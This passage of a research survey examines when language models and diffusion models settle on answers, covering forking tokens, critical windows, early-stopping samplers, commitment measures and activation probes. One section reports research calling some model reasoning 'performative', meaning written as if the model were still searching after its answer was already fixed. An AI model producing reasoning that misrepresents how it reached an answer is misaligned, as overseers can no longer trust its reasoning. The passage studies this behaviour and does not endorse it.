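This matches the image rule of Biroli and colleagues, in which the signal fades as $e^{-t}$. The speciation time in the discrete study is $\tfrac14\ln\Lambda$ rather than $\tfrac12\ln\Lambda$ only because its signal fades as $e^{-2t}$.

The rule worked well for a discrete diffusion model trained on black-and-white pictures of the digits 1 and 8. With $\Lambda=32.77$, it predicted a split at about step 294 of 500, and the generated 1s and 8s separated at around that step. But the model received the desired digit as a label, so these runs show when the two digits become distinguishable, not when a model without a label would settle on one.

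A separate calculation used the training pictures to work out how often two completions of the same noisy picture would show the same digit. For three pairs of digits, the curves crossed at the predicted time. Neither test involved masking or text.

### Right answers at half time

In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how early LLaDA-8B's predictions matched the right answer on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For runs that ended with the right answer, they recorded the first step at which the model's most probable tokens at the answer positions matched that answer, even if the sampler had not yet written them.

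By the halfway point, up to 97% of these runs on GSM8K and up to 99% on MMLU had matched. The result depended heavily on how the sampler chose tokens to remask, and on whether the researchers placed "Answer:" near the end of the blank text to mark where the answer belonged. The table shows the results for GSM8K.

| Tokens remasked | "Answer:" added | Matched by 25% of steps | Matched by 50% of steps |
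|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | No | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Lowest confidence | Yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | No | 88.5% | 97.2% |

Part of the gap between the first and last rows probably arises because the two set-ups also differed in whether the sampler worked in blocks. With low-confidence remasking, it completed the 256-token text in eight blocks from left to right, so halfway through it had written only the first four. With random remasking, it worked on the whole text at once and could fill positions near the answer much earlier.

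Random remasking also made the model less accurate. In another test on GSM8K, the model solved 63.8% of the problems with random remasking and 71.3% with low-confidence remasking. The table counts only successful runs, so the last row may contain a larger share of easy problems.

A first match also doesn't show that the model has settled on the answer. On a question with four options, a model that kept switching between them would soon give the right one by chance. For runs that ended with a wrong answer, Li, Zhou and colleagues instead recorded the last time the answer changed, which was usually in the final fifth of the run. They concluded that the model remains uncertain when it is wrong. But the last change can't come before the first match in the same run, so it isn't fair to compare the two measures.

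In one of their examples, the model wrote the answer before the calculation that justifies it. The problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs two bolts of blue and half as much white. About halfway through generation, the text already contained "The answer is 3", while the calculation "2 / 2 = 1" was still masked. Ordinary language models can also determine an answer before they write out the reasoning, but they have to write the text in order.

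### Stopping before the last step

If the answer is ready early, the remaining steps may be unnecessary. Li, Zhou and colleagues built a method called Prophet, which measures how far the best token leads the runner-up at the answer positions. When the average lead is large enough, Prophet fills all the remaining blanks in one step. The required lead falls as the run goes on.

The largest saving was on Sudoku, where another masked model, Dream-7B, needed 3.4 times fewer steps and still solved 89% of the puzzles. On GSM8K, LLaDA-8B needed 1.63 times fewer steps and scored 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for full runs. On a programming test, the number of steps fell by a factor of only 1.2.

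Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026), in *Just on Time*, found much larger losses when they tested Prophet. On GSM8K, Dream-7B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 68.6%, whereas Li, Zhou and colleagues had reported a fall of 0.1 points. The settings may explain part of the difference. Late in the run, Kohut and colleagues let Prophet stop at a lead of 2.5, while the original GSM8K tests required 3.5.

Their own method checks each token separately. For Dream-7B, it fixes a token once its probability is 90 times that of the runner-up, or at a lower ratio if neighbouring tokens are already in place. This cut the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 on GSM8K, where accuracy fell to 78.8%, and by a factor of 19.6 on the programming test, where accuracy fell from 59.1% to 58.5%. A ratio of 10 cut GSM8K accuracy to 61.9%.

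Kohut and colleagues also calculated how often a fixed token would have changed if the sampler had waited. Suppose the model's probabilities are correct and the true token is one of the top two. With a ratio of $\tau$, the runner-up's share of their combined probability is at most $1/(1+\tau)$, and it must reach one half to overtake the leader. Correct probabilities don't drift predictably as more text appears, so this share behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that it ever reaches one half is at most

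$$\frac{2}{1+\tau}.$$

For $\tau=90$ this is 2.2%, or at most 5.6 changes on average in a 256-token text. In practice, 87.4% of 500 GSM8K runs gave the same final answer as a full run. The mistakes that remained at high thresholds were often a single wrong token, predicted with high confidence at a key step in the reasoning, such as "×2" where the solution needed "/2". A stricter threshold can't reliably prevent these mistakes, because the model's confidence is wrong.

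Stopping the whole text at once can also work with a different rule. In *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged the lead over the entire response and smoothly lowered the required value. This made instruction-trained versions of Dream and LLaDA generate text 3.8 to 4 times faster while keeping at least 99.8% of the original score on average. The ten benchmarks included summarization and translation, where they found that earlier stopping methods broke down. With cautious settings, versions without instruction training were only 4–14% faster. Instruction training made the models' uncertainty fall faster during generation.

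### Early prediction without a measured window

These results show that the answer can be predicted early, but they don't establish a critical window because they don't show that other answers were still possible beforehand. If a model answers 3 in nearly every run on the robe problem, the prompt has already fixed the answer, so it isn't decided during generation. An early match may only show when that answer appears in the network's predictions.

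Li, Zhou and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With low-confidence remasking, this makes the output depend only on the prompt. Resuming from any saved state would give the same answer every time, as with a deterministic image sampler, even if the model's predictions still changed several times along the way.

To find a critical window, researchers would need questions whose answers vary from run to run and a sampler that draws tokens at random. They could then resume generation many times from each of many steps and count the answers. If the answers stayed mixed for most of the run and then came to agree within a few steps, that would be a critical window. If one answer steadily became more common, the answer would have been fixed gradually, even if a stopping rule could predict it early.

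## Where in a text does a language model settle its answer?

Researchers have tested ordinary language models by resuming generation from many points in a text and counting how often each answer results. On some questions, a single word or sentence settles the answer. On many others, the answer is almost certain from the start, or the odds shift gradually.

The method repeats the earlier resuming experiment after every token of one finished text. At each position, the shares of completions that end in each answer form the *outcome distribution*. If 40 of 100 completions end in answer B when the text stops at token 33, and 95 do when it stops at token 34, then token 34 is a *forking point* because it sharply changes the odds.

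### A name, a digit and a bracket

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this procedure to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, using about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They produced a base text for each question by greedy decoding. At every position in that text, they tried up to ten of the likeliest next tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 completions after each one. A second model extracted the final answer from each completion. Analyzing each base text took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

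If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of answers after token $w$ at position $t$, the outcome distribution at that position is the average over the possible tokens:

$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w}.$$

To find sudden changes, they measured how far $o_t$ was from the distribution at the start of the text. They then used a statistical model to fit these distances with straight lines that could break at any position. They counted a text as having a change point if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no break.

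| Task | What the model has to do | Texts with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 27% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

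Some of these change points are the places where the model writes the answer. In LastLetter, the probabilities often stayed split between answers until the answer's letters appeared. In a physics question from MMLU, the model wrote a formula that gives 8.9 m/s². For the first digit of the result, it then assigned a probability of 54% to 9 and 29% to 8, so greedy decoding produced the wrong answer, 9.8.

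Other forks came well before the answer. In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until the 34th token, when the model named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Almost all completions from that point gave Mia Sara as the answer. The model later made a second false statement, that she had appeared in a certain film, but the outcome was already fixed.

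The most surprising forks were at punctuation marks. In a GSM8K problem about electricity, the most common final answer was $3,528 if an opening bracket followed "weekly consumption", and $504 if "by" did. Both were wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most probable at the start. Many forking tokens had a high probability.

The results have two statistical weaknesses. The change-point model gave many false alarms in texts whose odds hardly moved, and Bigelow and colleagues adjusted its noise setting by hand to reduce them. Their formula also weights each completion by its probability. Since the language model already samples likely completions more often, this counts their likelihood twice, and a few completions can dominate a group of 30.

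The outcome can also be a feature of a story, such as a character's gender. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse and compared the stories that followed different openings. When the opening didn't specify the nurse's gender, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Openings with a male nurse led to more same-sex couples, while openings with a female nurse changed little. Even after "nurse and his partner", some stories made the nurse a woman, so words that seem to settle a feature don't always do so.

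### How much of the movement is noise?

Small samples also produce apparent jumps. If an outcome has a true probability of 50% at two neighbouring positions and an experimenter draws $S$ completions from each, the two measured shares will typically differ by about $1/\sqrt{2S}$. A text of 200 tokens contains about 200 such comparisons, so some of the differences will be much larger.

| Completions per position | Typical difference due to chance | Difference that chance exceeds about once in 200 comparisons |
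|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured this noise on 100 MMLU questions. They cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's texts at every token and those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, at every sentence. They sampled 200 completions for each likely next token (1,000 for two of the questions) and generated 1.77 billion tokens for the main dataset.

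With more samples, most of the jagged movement disappeared, and the curves were flat or drifted slowly apart from a few sharp forks. On the two questions with 1,000 samples, the distance between independent estimates fell almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt S$, so halving the noise took four times as many completions. Because any set of independent samples should follow this law, the result mainly confirms that the experiment had no other large source of random error and that the remaining forks were real.

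The same study found a way to estimate the curves with fewer completions. It looks for change points, then averages neighbouring positions, but never across a change point. With 30 completions at every fourth token, this was as accurate overall as using 3.3 times as many completions without averaging. At the largest forks, it was slightly less accurate than the raw data.

The spacing between measurements matters most near a fork. With 30 completions per likely token, the average error within ten tokens of a fork was 0.067 when the measurements were four tokens apart, 0.094 at eight and 0.159 at sixteen. The error hardly rose at wider spacings, because the measurements had effectively missed the fork.

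Bigelow and colleagues tested only two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions. They capped completions at 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. In one DeepSeek example, completions stopped reaching any answer at the fork, so the fork may reflect this cap rather than a switch between answers. The method's 90% uncertainty ranges contained the true value only 48–64% of the time on the questions used to develop it. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

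### A limit on large jumps

An elementary calculation shows how many large jumps a text can contain. Choose an outcome in advance, such as "gives answer B", and let $p_t$ be its probability once the model has written $t$ tokens. The probability now is the average of the probabilities after each possible next token:

$$p_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{\le t})\;p_{t+1}(w).$$

If the model samples its next token with these same probabilities, the expected change in $p_t$ at each step is therefore zero. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. The gambler's money in the earlier calculation for masked models is another example.

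Because no change can be predicted from the ones before it, the expected squares of the changes simply add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}[p_T^2]-p_0^2\;\le\;p_0(1-p_0).$$

The last step holds because $p_T$, the probability at the end, lies between 0 and 1, so its square is at most $p_T$, whose average is $p_0$. The two sides are equal when the finished text completely settles the outcome.

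The total is at most one quarter. A jump above one half contributes more than a quarter, so a text contains at most one such jump on average. For jumps of size $j$ or more, the average number is at most $p_0(1-p_0)/j^2$.

| Probability at the start | Jumps above 0.5 | Jumps of 0.2 or more | Jumps of 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at most 1 | at most 6.3 | at most 25 |
| 0.8 | at most 0.64 | at most 4 | at most 16 |
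| 0.95 | at most 0.19 | at most 1.2 | at most 4.8 |

These are averages over many sampled texts, so a single text can have more. The limit is equally compatible with a gradual choice. If a model starts with a probability of 0.5 for an answer and settles it in equal steps over 400 tokens, each token typically changes the probability by only 0.025.

Sampling noise can easily exceed this limit. In a 200-token text where an outcome's probability stays at 50%, estimates from 30 completions per position would give squared changes that add up to about 3.3, which is 13 times the largest total that real changes could produce on average. With 1,000 completions per position, the noise would contribute about 0.1.

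The calculation doesn't apply to text produced by greedy decoding. Suppose the most probable next token has a probability of 0.4 and leads to answer B, while several less probable tokens have a combined probability of 0.6 and lead to A. Before the choice, the probability of A is 0.6. If the model samples, that probability rises to 1 in 60% of cases and falls to 0 in the other 40%, so its average stays at 0.6. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the probability of A always falls to 0. Both forking studies used greedy base texts, so the calculation doesn't limit the average number of large jumps in them.

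The outcome also has to be chosen before anyone sees the text. Suppose a model picks one of ten equally likely answers with a single word. Whatever it picks, the probability of that answer rises from 0.1 to 1, so every text contains a jump of 0.9. For any answer fixed in advance, such a jump occurs in only one text in ten. Selecting only texts that end correctly has the same effect as choosing the outcome afterwards, because their probability of success must rise to 1.

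### Five blanks and seven benchmarks

Li and colleagues first tested their theorem where they could work out the critical windows in advance. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five sentences with two options each, the first being "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship". The first choice is open while the text ends in "1. The" and settled once the next letter is P or N. They cut finished answers at different points and used 10,000 generations to measure how often the model gave the same answers again.

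The probability jumped exactly where the theory predicted. If the choices were independent and each had two equally likely options, the chance of recovering all five answers would be 1 in 32 before the first choice and would double with each one. The positions of the jumps are unsurprising, because the model states each choice outright and the rest of the format is fixed. The experiment tests the theorem only in this simple case, not on text where the decisive words are unknown.

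The researchers used 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks covering maths, science, logic and general knowledge. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3-7B wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers then ran the forward-reverse experiment with 100 completions at each of several cuts. They counted a critical window wherever the share of completions that gave the original answer rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts.

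On MATH, a set of competition problems, such windows occurred in 42.2% of texts from Llama, 16.6% from Qwen and 30.2% from Phi-3. In one example from another benchmark, Qwen had to count the quadrilaterals that can be formed from the centre and five corners of a regular pentagon. The window contained the false claim that every quadrilateral must include the centre, which led Qwen to answer 10 instead of 15.

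On every benchmark, texts with a critical window were less accurate than texts without one. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama | Phi-3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 42 | 36 | 3 |
| ARC Challenge | 53 | 50 | 38 |
| ARC Easy | 73 | 28 | 40 |
| LogiQA | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| MATH | 41 | 36 | 46 |
| MMLU | 45 | 38 | 26 |
| TruthfulQA | 44 | 42 | 55 |

A hundred completions are enough to detect jumps this large. Fewer than one in 300 comparisons would show a true rise of 0.3 as a rise of more than 0.5. Texts whose true rise is close to 0.5 could fall on either side of the threshold, so the exact percentages are less certain than the existence of large jumps.

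The spacing of the cuts is a bigger problem. The window marked in the pentagon solution is more than 70 words long, so the odds could have changed at one word or gradually across the whole passage. If neighbouring cuts were 40 tokens apart, an increase of 0.013 at each token would count as a critical window. A fall and recovery between two cuts would not show up. To tell a sudden change from a gradual one, researchers would have to cut these texts again at every token within each window.

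Li and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and found no consistent effect across the three models. For this comparison, they measured the size of a window as the largest jump in a text, using only 25 completions per cut. With so few completions, the estimate of each jump is noisy, so taking the largest one tends to overstate the window's size.

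### Why windows accompany wrong answers

The gap in accuracy could arise even if sudden choices don't cause mistakes. A model might answer a question correctly nine times in ten, with a single word deciding the result each time. At that word, the probability of the final answer rises from 0.9 to 1 in the correct texts and from 0.1 to 1 in the wrong ones. Only the wrong texts then contain a jump of more than 0.5, even though a single word decided the answer in every text.

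The probability of an unlikely answer has further to rise than that of a likely one. If a model usually answers a question correctly, its wrong answers are unlikely, so they will tend to come with larger jumps. On questions it usually gets wrong, its rare correct answers should have more windows. Sorting the questions by the model's usual accuracy would test this explanation.

Question difficulty also contributes. When a model gives the same answer to a question 95% of the time, there is little room for large jumps. There is more room when its answers are split among several options, and such questions are often harder. A benchmark that mixes both kinds of question will therefore show more windows among wrong answers, even if the windows don't cause the errors. To show that they do, researchers have to change the text at the suspected point and compare the results.

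### Changing a single token

Two studies from late 2024 identified influential tokens and used them to train models. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, calls them *pivotal tokens*. Its example is a MATH problem that GPT-4o solved 31% of the time. The report estimates the chance of success after each token from 529 completions. The word "negative" made success likely, although the model had been more likely to choose "product" at that point. A later token, an opening bracket followed by "a", had a probability of only 12% and put the solution at risk again.

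The search for pivotal tokens estimates the probability of success before and after a whole stretch of text. If the two estimates differ enough, it splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part, down to single tokens. Because it doesn't test every position, it can miss tokens whose effects cancel out. If the probability rises and then falls within a stretch, the two estimates may be about the same.

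Each pivotal token then yields a training pair, in which the same beginning is followed once by a token that raises the chance of success and once by a token that lowers it. Phi-4 learned from these pairs through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes preferred outputs more probable than rejected ones. The rejected token can still begin a valid solution. For example, multiplying both sides of an equation with fractions by each denominator is as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied.

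Adding this training stage raised the final model's score from 52.4% to 56.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 77.6% to 80.4% on MATH. Some other scores stayed the same or fell slightly. The comparison removes the whole stage, which has about 250,000 examples, so it can't show whether single-token pairs work better than pairs of complete answers to the same questions.

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied only wrong solutions. They sampled 64 completions after each token of a solution. The *critical token* was the first one after which no completion was correct, provided the success rate stayed below 5% for all later tokens. In one GSM8K solution, it was the word "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

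They found critical tokens in all 100 MATH solutions and 99 of the 100 GSM8K solutions they examined. This alone is weak evidence that solutions fail suddenly. Once a wrong solution has stated its answer, completions will nearly always be wrong, so almost every wrong solution must contain a critical token. The success rate can also fall to zero gradually. Even with a true rate of 4%, all 64 completions would fail about 7% of the time.

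Replacing the token is a more direct test. When Lin and colleagues made Llama-3-8B generate any other token at that position, about 30% of completions were correct, and more than 90% of problems had at least one correct completion among 64. The token therefore mattered in many of these solutions. In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, it was not the token that human annotators had marked as the error.

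A large effect from replacing a token doesn't imply a large jump in the outcome distribution. Suppose the model chooses the critical token 90% of the time and always fails after it, while the alternatives lead to success in 30% of cases. The chance of success just before the token is 3%, so writing it lowers the chance by three percentage points. The replacement experiment measures how much another choice would help, but the outcome distribution also depends on how likely that choice was.

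Resampling took about 580,000 extra tokens per GSM8K solution, too many for a large training set. For training, Lin and colleagues instead compared two auxiliary models, one trained on correct solutions and one on incorrect ones, and penalised tokens to which the second assigned a much higher probability than the first. Across three models, average accuracy on GSM8K reached 77.2%, compared with 75.4% for the best existing method and 67.0% before training. On 500 MATH problems, it reached 33.4%, compared with 32.3% and 30.1%. These gains support using the auxiliary models' scores, but they are not a direct test of the tokens found by resampling.

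A later method looks for the tokens that a correct solution depends on. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from a correct greedy solution. At each position, it substitutes the next most probable tokens, one at a time, and continues greedily. It marks the original token as critical if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer. Because it generates only one continuation per alternative, it shows whether the greedy continuation fails, but not how often sampled continuations would fail.

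### Sentences that redirect the reasoning

Recent reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a sentence is a more practical unit than a token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, and they resumed generation 100 times at each sentence.

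Many completions simply restate the original sentence in other words. To see what would happen otherwise, they kept only completions that began with a sufficiently different sentence. For an original sentence $S$ and its replacement $T$, the importance of $S$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid T\not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S)\,\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had more influence on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

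In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, giving 20, but this includes a leading zero, so the correct answer is 19. The expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model stated a plan to convert the number to decimal first. The model took several more steps to reach the decimal value, 419,430, so the plan had raised the expected accuracy before the calculation produced a result.

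Forcing the model to answer immediately gives a different result. At sentence 13, forced answers were still always wrong because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across the 20 solutions, forced answers changed most during calculations, whereas resampling identified the plans that led to those calculations. Li and colleagues also found that forced answers matched the original answer less often than resumed ones did, especially in maths. As with Dalton's unfinished sums, a poor forced answer doesn't mean the model would fail if allowed to continue.

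The importance score has the same limitation as token replacement. If 95 of 100 completions begin with roughly the same plan, the score depends on the remaining five, which are too few for a reliable estimate. The score may also be high even though the model was very unlikely to begin with a different plan. Bogdan and colleagues also note that several sentences can each be enough to lead to the same answer. Replacing one of them may then leave the answer unchanged, because the model reaches it in another way.

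## Has the model decided before it writes the answer?

Language models often favour their final answer well before they write it. On easy questions, this preference can exist before the reasoning begins, while on harder ones it usually forms during the reasoning. Estimates of when a model commits to an answer range from the first few tokens of a response to its last few lines, partly because researchers define commitment differently.

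In most of this work, researchers avoid resampling because it takes a lot of compute. They either force the model to answer partway through its reasoning or calculate how probable each answer would be if they did.

### Yes or no in five lines

The most precise definition comes from *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, which covers questions with two possible answers. At each token $t$, the study compares the probabilities that the model would go straight on to state "yes" or "no":

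$$\delta_t=\ln P(\text{yes}\mid x_{\le t})-\ln P(\text{no}\mid x_{\le t}).$$

At $\delta_t=0$ the two answers are equally probable, and at $\delta_t=2$ "yes" has 88% of their combined probability. The model commits at the first token where its eventual answer has at least 88% of the combined probability, provided that this answer stays ahead until it appears in the text. The study calls this *finite-answer commitment* because the definition covers only a fixed set of answers.

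Qwen3-4B, a small model, filled in five-line templates. In the main task, it added four numbers, wrote whether the total was even or odd, and ended with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". On average, its preference for one verdict settled 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict in three versions of this task, and 31 tokens before it in another task that asked which of two sums was larger. The verdict came after only 37 to 54 tokens, so the preference settled about 60% of the way through the even-or-odd tasks and 15% of the way through the comparison.

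Part of the lead in the even-or-odd tasks arises because the template requires the word "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so the model has effectively answered before the answer counts as visible in the study. The result in the comparison task is more striking because the model's preference typically settled before it had written out both sums.

The early preference was also sometimes wrong. Qwen3-4B got ten of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in eight of those it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before stating it.

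### Choosing a move in a maze

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* studies much longer reasoning and a choice among four moves. Its agent, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a small grid of walls and open cells, collect a key and unlock a door. The model wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted this reasoning at up to 80 points per move, forced a choice at each point and recorded the probability of each direction.

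The median commitment point of 49%, mentioned earlier, is where one move becomes and stays the most probable, however narrowly. If its probability must also stay above 0.8, the median rises to 65%. Commitment came earlier in short reasoning (32% of the way through the shortest quarter of the texts) than in long reasoning (60% for the longest quarter). In 753 decisions, the text contained a clear statement of the chosen move. In all but one of these, the forced preference had stabilised before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

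The study describes the decision as gradual. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The chance that the preferred move would change by the next stopping point fell from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move changed again later in 8.9% of cases.

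These changes rarely came from correcting a mistake about the maze. The researchers asked the model about its surroundings, such as whether a wall blocked the way left. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with one of these answers becoming right or wrong. In three separate cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway.

The *belief-action gap* measures such mismatches. The researchers estimated the agent's position from its activations, and the value it assigned to each position from its choices. The gap is the value the agent loses by not choosing the best move according to those estimates. On average, it fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. The size of this fall is uncertain because the estimated values correctly predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random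 guessing.

### Why commitment in addition comes so late

Dalton found that the model committed to an answer much later in four- and six-digit addition. After each step of a written calculation, Dalton asked the model for the sum, and counted the run as committed once the answer was right and stayed right at every later step. Dalton used three versions of Olmo-3-7B, saved at successive stages of training, and gave each version's calculations to all three.

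| Study | Possible answers | What commitment requires | When it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Does a Language Model Commit?* | 2 | The eventual answer reaches 88% and stays ahead | On average, about 60% of the way through the even-or-odd tasks and 15% through the comparison |
| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | 4 | The eventual move stays the most probable | Median of 49% |
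| Dalton | Any number | The forced answer is correct and stays correct | In at most 19% of runs by halfway, and at most 44% by 80% of the way |

The percentages for Dalton are the highest for any combination of model, calculation and problem length. Even by the end of the reasoning, only 40% to 84% of runs had committed to an answer.

The definitions explain some of the difference. A wrong move in the maze can still count as a commitment, but a run that ends in a wrong sum does not under Dalton's definition. A forced move is also one of only four options, whereas every digit of a sum must be right. A single later mistake cancels an earlier commitment, so the test is strict when there are many checks. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a slip, 45% of runs would fail at least one of 30 checks, even though the model would answer 98% of checks correctly.

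The task probably matters too. A half-finished sum can bias the model towards intermediate results, while a half-finished plan for crossing a maze may already favour one direction. None of the three studies applied another's definition to its own runs, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

### What a forced answer leaves out

Dalton's unfinished sums, described earlier, show that a forced answer can differ from the eventual one. The fully trained version of Olmo-3 got only 17 of 100 sums right when stopped two thirds of the way through its calculations, but 97 when allowed to finish.

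In sampled text, the chance of eventual success is a martingale, so it can't fall in most runs and then predictably recover. Forced accuracy did, so the limit on large jumps doesn't apply to forced answers, which can change many times while the likely outcome stays the same. The average of six switches per move in the maze may therefore overstate how often the eventual choice was in doubt. To find out, the researchers would have to let the model continue many times from the points where its forced choice changed.

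### One sentence or a gradual shift?

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found much more sudden changes, even in gpt-oss-20b, the model from the maze. They cut off solutions to maths, logic and science questions after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They measured its confidence as the probability of the answer's most likely first token. The sentence that raised confidence most is what they called the *commitment boundary*. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and the boundary came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the benchmark. In a version of Google's Gemma 4, it came only 13–23% of the way through.

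Scalena and colleagues kept only solutions in which the reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This guarantees a large overall rise, but that rise could have been spread over many sentences, so the result is still good evidence that forced answers often change suddenly. Some boundaries may be sentences that state the result of a calculation, which a forced answer can then copy. To check for such copying, the maze study used only points before the model first mentioned a move as an option. The average probability of the eventual move still rose from 0.35 to 0.92.

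As with pictures, a gradual average can hide sudden changes in individual runs. But in the maze, the repeated switches suggest that many decisions involved more than one jump. Many maths solutions also passed through a confident wrong guess before reaching the final answer, and these solutions were more than twice as long as the others.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this on competition maths problems by slightly altering some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. Altering a fifth of the numbers after the boundary left 95% of answers unchanged, compared with 61% when the changes came before it. Altering half the numbers left 72% of answers unchanged after the boundary and 27% before it.

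The comparison is uneven because the model could still rely on the intact earlier reasoning when the researchers altered the later text, but had no chance to recover when they altered the earlier part and removed the rest. The later text can still affect the result, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues also warn that this text may serve purposes a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as preparing for a follow-up question.

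### Easy questions and hard ones

If a model's answer is already fixed, the reasoning it writes may only look like a search for one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues call such reasoning *performative* in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). They used three methods to predict the final answers of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from unfinished reasoning. They trained probes on the models' activations, forced the models to answer early, and had another language model judge whether the text had reached an answer.

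On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the model reading the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's changed as the text grew, where 0 means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so even its reasoning on hard questions was partly performative by this measure.

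In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe gave the eventual answer a probability of more than 90% before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about printing part of a list in Python, the probe at first gave the highest probability to an answer that was right only for Python 2. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point as the text, when the model identified the question as being about Python 3.

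The gap on easy questions is partly a product of the method. To stop the reader from solving the question itself, it was allowed to reply that the text didn't yet contain enough information, while the probe and the forced-answer method always produced an answer. The reader therefore does worse at first on an easy question, even if anyone could guess the answer from the question alone. In that case the prompt has already determined the answer, as in some of the early predictions from text diffusion models.

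Expressions of doubt were a weak sign of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU runs, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer stayed above 90% throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals made up 2.0% of the steps in these runs and 4.5% in the others. Changes in the text did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's output.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that a question's difficulty determines how early the answer is available. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. They may disagree because Scalena and colleagues removed the questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which are the most likely to show a very early answer.

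### Traces of the road not taken

A single probability for the final answer doesn't show which other answers the model could still reach. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model's activations also carry this information. They used resampling to estimate the distribution of outcomes at each token of ten solutions by Llama-3.2-3B, then trained probes to predict the whole distribution from the activations at that token.

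The probes had an average error of 0.11, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. To test how much could be predicted from the text alone, Zur and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, as it processed the same text. That probe's error was 0.19, while always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of the information about the possible outcomes was therefore in the text, but Llama's own activations seem to have contained some more.

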